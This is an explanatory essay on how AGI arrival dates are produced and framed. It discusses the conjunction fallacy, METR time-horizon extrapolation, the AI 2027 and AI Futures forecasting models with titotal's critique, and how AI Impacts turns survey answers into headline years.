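Applying these findings to technology forecasts is an inference. A student choosing between £370 and £450 assumes that both payments will arrive and only has to decide whether the larger one is worth the wait. Someone who reads that AGI will arrive by 2030 isn't choosing between payments, and may doubt that AGI will arrive at all.

Journalists writing about AI use both calendar years and lengths of time, as in the article about Shane Legg's forecast. An experimenter could easily show "by 2028" to some readers and "in roughly two years" to others, then ask how near and how likely the event seemed.

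Naming a year could make a prediction feel nearer but less believable. The MIT students who saw a date expected less growth before it. If people treat AI the same way, "by 2030" may seem to leave less time for progress than "in the next four years", so AGI would feel closer but harder to achieve in time.

### A convincing story with a low probability

Forecasters can also make a date more believable by explaining how the predicted event will come about. A step-by-step story often sounds more plausible than a bare prediction, even though every extra step gives it another way to be wrong. Two events can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Judging the combination to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy.

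Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave questions about the following year to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the first group's question covered a suspension with or without an invasion.

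Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern when they asked about oil, and when they asked 245 students about a flood. The figures are geometric means, which reduce the effect of very high answers on the average.

| Who answered | Outcome in 1983 | Cause in the longer version | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
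| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Students | Flood drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The version that mentioned only a flood also covered all of North America, not just California. The students who read it still rated it less likely than other students rated a California flood caused by an earthquake.

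Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an outcome is, given its cause, than how likely both are to happen. An invasion of Poland could well have led to a break in relations, so people start from that fairly high probability and don't lower it enough for the chance that the invasion never happens.

In another study, Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the link between the two events matters. They asked whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Most people (58%) wrongly chose the second answer. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the equivalent mistake.

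A good defence of the forecasters is that the two groups saw different questions, and the longer one may have reminded people of a danger they hadn't considered. Someone who suddenly thinks of an invasion of Poland has reason to raise their estimate for a break in relations, whether or not the question mentions the invasion. In that case, the forecasters would have failed to imagine the invasion rather than made an error in logic.

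This defence doesn't work when the same person answers both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of them made it higher.

How researchers ask the question makes a difference, though. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors disappear when people think about frequencies, such as how many men out of 100, instead of probabilities (Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). Tversky and Kahneman also found ways of asking that reduced the error. To think in frequencies, a reader of an AI scenario could imagine 100 possible futures and count how many match every step.

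All three forecasts in the table named 1983 in both versions, so these experiments tested the effect of adding a cause, not a date. But a forecaster who lays out a timeline has to fill it with events that lead to one another. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* makes a similar point about futurists, asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. AI 2027, a scenario that reached a large audience, is a story with dated steps.

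### What each step costs

Suppose a story about AI has five steps, and each is 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. Every step sounds like a safe bet, but the chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

or 33%. The chance is already down to 64% after two steps and 51% after three.

Adding dates makes the whole story even less likely to come true. Suppose each step, if it happens, has a 70% chance of happening on schedule, provided the earlier ones did. Each step then has a 56% chance of happening on time, and the whole story has about a 6% chance of coming true on schedule.

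The condition "if all the earlier ones have happened" matters a lot in this calculation because one success often makes the next more likely. If the first step is 80% likely and each of the four later steps is 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 65% chance. A critic who judges each step separately and multiplies the results may therefore get a figure that is much too low.

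An unlikely story can also have a likely ending. In the first example, the story fails 67% of the time, but AI could still reach the same milestone by another route. If it did so in half of those cases, the milestone would have a 66% chance overall.

Tversky and Kahneman also warned of the opposite mistake, in which people tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A writer can describe one route to AGI by 2030 in vivid detail, but it is much harder to write a gripping story about dozens of small problems, any of which could cause a delay.

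### An experiment with AI dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of dates in AI forecasts. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group got no timeline. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts covered jobs ranging from software engineer and legal clerk to teacher and nurse.

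Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on policies including limits on automation, retraining and a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone).

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally didn't increase people's concern about job loss or their support for any of these three policies. The forecasts also did little to change when people expected job losses. Combined, the three groups that read a forecast were somewhat more concerned about unemployment than the fourth group, but no keener on government action.

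When Menon and Zhang looked at each date separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, this worry was about losing jobs within the next decade, and it was higher after the 2060 forecast than after the 2026 one. This is strange, because a forecast for 2060 gives people little reason to fear for their jobs before 2034.

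Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible. In March 2024, 2026 was at most 33 months away, and most people could see that their workplaces had hardly changed. Anyone who dismissed the 2026 forecast had no reason to worry about it. Accepting the 2060 forecast might have led people to start thinking about AI and jobs more generally.

Many people might doubt such a forecast from the start. In a Swedish survey of 1,026 people, only 28.4% expected AGI, while 40.9% expected AI to cause mass unemployment (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). Americans may think differently, but a reader who doesn't expect AGI at all is unlikely to believe that it is two years away.

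The credibility explanation is still a guess, because Menon and Zhang didn't test how much people's trust in expert forecasts affected their answers. The result for 2060 may also be partly luck, since they compared three dates on several questions, and one comparison can easily stand out by chance. The finding that the dates had little effect overall is more secure than the one about 2060.

People might also answer differently now. They have seen AI improve for more than two and a half years since March 2024, so a forecast for two years ahead may sound less far-fetched. Menon and Zhang surveyed people only once, so their study can't show whether answers have changed.

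Even a perfect repeat of the experiment would not show whether naming a year is more persuasive than leaving it out, because all three groups that read a forecast saw a year. No group read the same warning with "in two years" or "some day" instead. The extra concern in those three groups could have come from reading that AI might replace teachers and nurses, whatever the date.

The participants also had to read what the researchers gave them. Outside a survey, a forecast first has to get people's attention, and a year in the headline may help with that even if it changes nobody's mind. Menon and Zhang didn't measure whether people would click on a dated forecast, remember it a month later or share it.

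They also did not study investors or government officials, who may have stronger reasons to care about the year. An investor deciding whether to pay for a data centre needs some idea of when demand will come. An official planning a retraining programme has to ask for the money in a particular year's budget. A forecast for 2030 could change what either of them does, even if it makes no difference to a member of the public.

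## How does a forecasting model turn uncertain inputs into a date?

A basic forecasting model needs three inputs: how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving and how capable it has to become. Arithmetic then gives the date. Forecasters can roughly measure the first two, but they have to choose the third, and that choice alone can move the date by years. More elaborate models add inputs, many of which are also guesses.

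### Measuring AI in hours of human work

Many forecasters use measurements from METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task that METR predicts the AI will complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it, and the AI is usually several times faster.

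To find the horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then gives the same tasks to the AI. The set METR used until May 2026 had 228 tasks (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). About four people typically attempted each one. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

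METR then fits a curve to each AI's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success and t is the time a person needs. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). With invented values of 3 for α and 0.6 for β, and t in minutes, that horizon is 32 minutes. The same AI's 80% horizon is about six and a half minutes, so it matters which one a forecaster uses.

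METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project. So a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do 27 hours of anybody's job. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

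### From a trend to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, this formula gives the wait until it reaches a target:

months to target = doubling time × log2(target ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. A target eight times the current horizon is three doublings away, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. At that rate, reaching a working month of about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times as long, would take 2.6 doublings, or 9.5 months. In March 2025, METR had reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The table shows what each doubling time implies for four possible targets, counting from 20 November 2026.

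| Required horizon | Doublings left | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | 28 months (March 2029) | 55 months (June 2031) |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months (September 2029) | 67 months (June 2032) |

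The doubling time depends on which years a forecaster counts. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. The recent rate is a better guide to the next few months, but it is based on fewer AI models and might reflect a temporary boost.

The choice of tasks also affects it. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks. The new horizons were generally within the old margins of error, but the trend through them was much steeper. *METR Time Horizons* reported that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding good results) used a large share of the companies'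 computing budgets. METR's November figure was also 3.6 months, so the slowdown hadn't shown up by then.

Mistakes about the current horizon usually matter less, because the formula uses its logarithm. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that is only 1.2 doublings, which would shift the forecast date by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people did the longer tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong.

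Uncertainty about a model's horizon can move the forecast date by a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months at the current rate. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the test had few very long tasks and people had often guessed how long those would take. Most tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks.

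The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this isn't true of METR's tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship is close to the one METR assumes, but a forecast for year-long tasks extends that relationship far beyond the tasks anyone has timed.

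Real work may also be harder than tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would add 18 months to a forecast date at METR's current rate. It would add more if horizons on real work are growing more slowly, as Naam argues they are at OpenAI. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from another index of AI ability. But METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, so the direction of the gap is credible.

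### Choosing the required horizon

No AI has yet replaced a company's programmers, so no test can show what horizon it would need to do that. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asks, "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" The second target is about ten doublings beyond the first. If the horizon doubles every four months, choosing the longer target makes the forecast date nearly three and a half years later.

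Forecasters who worked closely together have disagreed by almost as much. In the group's first model, published with AI 2027 in April 2025, one forecaster required an 80% horizon of a month and a half, while Eli Lifland required ten years, which is 80 times as long. Lifland set his target high because he thought METR's tidy tasks were easier than real work. That is a good reason to choose a longer horizon than the tests alone suggest, but it doesn't show whether the horizon should be one year or ten.

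Earlier forecasters had tried to get the required level from biology. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and predicted when developers would have that much. AI Futures Project gives the report's median as 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, objected in 2021 that engineers will build machines that use computing power very differently from the brain, so even a perfect measurement of the brain wouldn't give the date.

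### A curve that reaches infinity

The AI 2027 model predicted the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers 30 times faster. A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code in 2025 and published a long critique.

One version of the model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and extended it along one of several curves. The authors put a probability of about 40% on an ordinary exponential curve, with a doubling every 4.5 months. They put about another 40% on a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. On this curve, the total time for n doublings is

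4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

The total can never exceed 45 months, however large n is. After 45 months the horizon is infinite. titotal pointed out that this happens whatever the starting horizon, and the formula shows how little the start matters:

| Starting horizon | Doublings to a working month | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
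| 15 nanoseconds | 45.2 | 203 months | 45 months |

An AI whose horizon is 60 billion times shorter should be much further from replacing programmers. The ordinary curve puts it more than 13 years further away, but the superexponential curve adds only 16 months. Another reader ran the full simulation with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because most of the simulated futures did not use the superexponential curve.

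titotal accepted that a curve that reaches infinity isn't necessarily wrong over a short period. The main argument for the curve was that an AI needs fewer new skills to go from month-long tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects. METR's data couldn't settle the question because it had only 11 points, and titotal fitted two different curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

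The model also assumed for every curve that AI would speed up AI research, so even the "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran this assumption backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

titotal also found that a published graph didn't represent the model. The AI 2027 website showed a smooth curve of rising horizons, and two of the scenario's authors later posted new AI results on versions of it, as evidence that the forecast was on track. Lifland confirmed that the curve hadn't come from the model. After comparing it with actual runs, he agreed that it wasn't typical of them.

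Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that titotal had found real mistakes and paid a $500 bounty for them. They apologised for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve, and agreed they should have explained the "exponential" version better. They also admitted not making clear how far they had moved another input, the date when AI would master a set of research tasks, from the fitted curve in their write-up.

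They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that nobody could test every important part of such a model against data, and that leaving out the untestable parts would make the forecast worse. They still considered their model the "least bad" available. They accepted that an early date became significantly less likely without the superexponential curve, but still put its probability above 10%. This defence supports the claim that 2027 was possible, which needs only a modest probability, but it gives much less support to any particular median. In a later edit to the reply, Lifland wrote that the critique might lead to changes that moved the group's median significantly.

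### The AI Futures Model, step by step

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the model. The new version starts with a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that could do all of a leading AI company's programming. A company with this AI would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The forecaster then chooses the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The model converts that horizon into "effective compute", meaning the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better methods. If a new method gives the same result with half the computing power, effective compute doubles.

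The next input is the growth curve, which sets how much the horizon lengthens as effective compute grows. Users can pick an exponential curve or one that bends upwards or downwards. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer one that bends upwards, because they expect AI eventually to beat people at tasks of every length, which they think implies an infinite horizon. The forecasters had themselves noted a problem with this argument in their write-up of the AI 2027 model. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats a person, so an AI's horizon stays finite as long as it fails more often on longer tasks.

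With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, an exponential curve moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. An exponential curve combined with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

The model then adds feedback. As AI takes over more of the coding, researchers can set up experiments sooner, so effective compute grows faster and better AI arrives earlier. But new ideas become harder to find, and faster coding doesn't help much when researchers are waiting for computers to run their experiments. The model also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, since companies may run short of chips, money or energy. (Later stages of the model cover "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, and what happens once AI does all the research.)

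All of these inputs are uncertain, so the last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a value for each input from a range the forecaster has set, calculates an arrival date, and repeats the process many times. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 in 300 of 1,000 runs, the model gives it a 30% chance of arriving by then.

The table above, with four targets and two doubling times, can serve as a tiny simulation. If all eight combinations were equally likely, the chance of arrival in 2027 would be one in eight, and the median would be around the middle of 2029. The probabilities come entirely from the decision to count all eight equally, so they are not a finding about AI.

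Lifland adjusted the simulation's result to reach his final forecast, moving his median from late 2030 to mid-2032. He did so mainly because the model might contain mistakes or miss something important, such as a shortage of training data. He was glad he had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model.

With Lifland's median inputs, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference like this:

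| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about how horizons grow | About 1 year later |
| Less speed-up from AI that helps with research | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Allowing for the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year later |

The group says improving the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. The largest change concerned the speed-up from AI-assisted research, which titotal had criticised and which Kokotajlo and Lifland hadn't examined closely when they replied. They found that the old model had overlooked diminishing returns and that a bug had made the early speed-ups too large.

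### New inputs in April

Three months later, the group moved its dates back towards the present. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. That threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

Kokotajlo's reason was "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". This could count the same evidence twice, because the model already included Opus 4.6's measured horizon. The change makes sense if Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than its horizon suggested. He may have meant this, because the post also describes a boom in the use of coding agents.

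He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland chose 4.5. Their reasons were that METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, newly tested models had kept up the fast pace seen since 2024, and they had analysed the existing data further. This change probably mattered more than the lower target. If the 80% horizon is one hour and the target is a working year, 11 doublings remain, which take about 60 months at the old rate and 44 at the new one. The real model adds feedback and curves, so these sums give only a rough estimate of how much each change contributed.

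### Other ways to set the target

By August the group had stopped relying on time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in the method. Nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would, and people disagreed strongly about how sharply the curve should bend upwards.

They added two other ways to set the target: AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the part that grows is the uplift minus one. A simple version of the uplift model uses this formula:

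months to target = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. These give 5 × log2(19), or 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

The required uplift is easier to estimate than the required horizon, but the current uplift is hard to estimate. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff estimated 4x on average, which may be too high. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a current uplift of 4x gives a date of September 2027, and 1.04x gives spring 2030.

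The doubling time is partly a judgement too. Anthropic's surveys pointed to roughly 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose opinions he respects, had a sense that the true figure was longer.

Extrapolating revenue requires even less theory. In December 2025, AI Futures Project started with yearly revenue of about $20 billion at the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group called the method somewhat silly because every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off, and because nobody knows how much revenue would mean AGI had arrived.

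In August all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is evidence because the methods use different data, but the same few people chose the inputs and already had dates in mind. When each of them combined the methods in their own way, their medians were still more than two years apart, at November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. They disagreed far more about how late the Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

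### What a model adds to a guess

A published model lets other people check where a date comes from, which they can't do when someone just says "2030". The AI 2027 team had released its model's code, so titotal could find mistakes in it, and a METR researcher has published a simplified version of the model's successor. Anyone who thinks an AI needs a ten-year horizon can enter that figure on the AI 2027 team's website and see how the date changes.

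Working through a model can also change the forecaster's mind. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was that events would run a year or two behind AI 2027. The model gave a later date, and he mostly went with it.

However, forecasters can adjust the inputs until the answer matches what they already believed, perhaps without noticing. In the discussion after titotal's critique, Lifland said he had tried not to do this but probably had to some extent. He agreed that so many adjustable inputs were a reason to distrust the forecasts. A reader who sees only the final chart can't tell which inputs came from data and which from intuition.

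A simulation also covers only the uncertainty its makers thought to include. In November 2026, METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to conclude that AI progress was already 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They acknowledged that even the most aggressive of their August simulations had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by then. The new model seems to have underestimated how much AI would help in its own development, which the old model had overestimated.

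## How much does the date move when the question is asked differently?

Rewording a question about AI can move the median date by decades. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116.

Survey researchers have to word the question and turn thousands of different answers into one year, though they don't have to guess a growth curve or a required time horizon, as people building a forecasting model do.

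Both dates come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those contacted took part. AI Impacts kept the invitation vague about the topic so that people with strong views on it wouldn't be more likely to reply.

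### Every task or every occupation

The 2047 date is for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2116 date is for "full automation of labor", which applies the same test to every occupation instead of every task. In both definitions, the researchers told people to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

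These dates are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every job made up of those tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Instead, it was 69 years later. The gap was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

Different people answered the two questions (1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations), so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have had much the same beliefs.

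In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested several explanations without settling on one. Only the people who got the tasks question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain the gap only if researchers thought a disaster was quite likely. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the survey, puts the chance for tasks at 80% in 2110, the same year that the chance for occupations reaches 50%. To get from 80% to 50%, people would need to see about a 38% chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent automation altogether.

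The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking first about the jobs that are hardest to automate could easily make full automation seem further away.

People may also have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Or they may have given the date when employers would actually replace everyone, despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes this mistake when it describes the occupations date as requiring "economic deployment". Researchers hurrying through the survey could have misread the question in the same way.

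### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also asked each question in two ways. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within three set periods. Adamczewski lists the median answers:

| What people had to give | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
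| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

On the question about tasks, people asked for a year put a 50% chance 20 years away, while people asked for a probability put it 40 years away. After fitting curves to all the answers, Grace and colleagues got 17 and 34 years, or 2040 and 2057. They found the same pattern in earlier surveys. They don't know which form of the question gives more accurate answers, so they weight both equally.

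One likely reason for the difference is that asking when the chance will reach 90% assumes that it will. People who doubt this have to give an enormous number of years, while people asked for the chance itself can answer "0%". Some did give enormous numbers, and the average answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years.

In both forms of the question, the researchers asked about a number of years from the time of the survey. Respondents did not have to name a calendar year, and the headline date of 2047 was worked out afterward.

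### How thousands of answers become one year

To get a headline date, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. The curve gives that person's estimated chance of arrival by any given year. They then averaged these chances across all respondents for each year. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers put the chance that a milestone arrives by 2047 at 95%, 50% and 5%. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the headline date, although one researcher is almost certain the milestone will arrive by then and another is almost certain it won't. The real answers about occupations were split rather like this. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave chances near zero and another gave chances near 100%.

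The choice of average matters when opinions are so uneven. If five people put the chance of arrival by 2060 at 0%, 1%, 4%, 60% and 95%, the mean is 32% and the median is 4%.

The curves also change some people's answers. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through a person's three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted curve raised to 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that match all three answers, but the combined result hardly changed.

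The narrow band on the published chart is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it shrinks as more people take the survey, even if they disagree just as much. Readers can also mistake it for the range of expert opinion. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

### One range instead of two dates

Adamczewski argued that AI Impacts should combine the answers about tasks and occupations, because they are arguably two ways of asking about the same event. Publishing two dates lets people choose the one they prefer. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither.

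He counted the two questions equally and used the median chance for each year instead of the mean:

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation puts the 50% date for occupations at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

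The combined 80% date is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone because the combined forecast uses the median. A minority who think full automation may never happen can keep the mean below 80% for centuries but have little effect on the median. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement and moderate confidence in combining the questions.

He recommended giving two points on the curve and describing how much experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%. If there is room for only one short sentence, he would give 2048 to 2103 as the period when experts most expect full automation to become possible.

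This range is better than a single year, but it could still mislead people. It covers only 60% of the probability, and there is a 20% chance of arrival before it starts. Someone who had read "2047" earlier might also think that experts had become more cautious, even though both statements come from the same survey.

### What changed between surveys

Comparing surveys is safer than relying on any one date, because AI Impacts has kept the wording of its questions almost identical. The date for tasks barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. In 2023 it fell by 13 years, to 2047, and the date for occupations fell by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts invited people from more conferences in 2023, but their opinions were similar to those of the other respondents.

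Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks already had dates within ten years, so they couldn't move much earlier. The 2023 survey also asked when AI would solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Respondents put this 27 years away, but AI has since done it.

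The subtitle of AI Impacts' report on its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so expected dates seem to have kept moving earlier.

### A panel with a different milestone

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave dates that look similar to AI Impacts' date for tasks, but its definition of AGI leaves out physical work. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047.

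The panel's milestone should be easier to reach than machines doing every task better than people, yet in 2026 its experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents had in 2023. This doesn't show that experts have become more pessimistic, because the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and it had to predict when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists.

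The definition can also change within one report. In a footnote, the institute describes AGI as a commercial system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than matching a 90th-percentile professional, as in the main definition, but it leaves out the cost limit. Quoting "2050" with the footnote's definition therefore misstates the forecast.

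### People closer to AI companies

People at AI companies tend to give much earlier dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) blog summary of the panel's first results gives the range for industry leaders as 2026 to 2029.

Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, but not all of it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults on the same points. By 2030, 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

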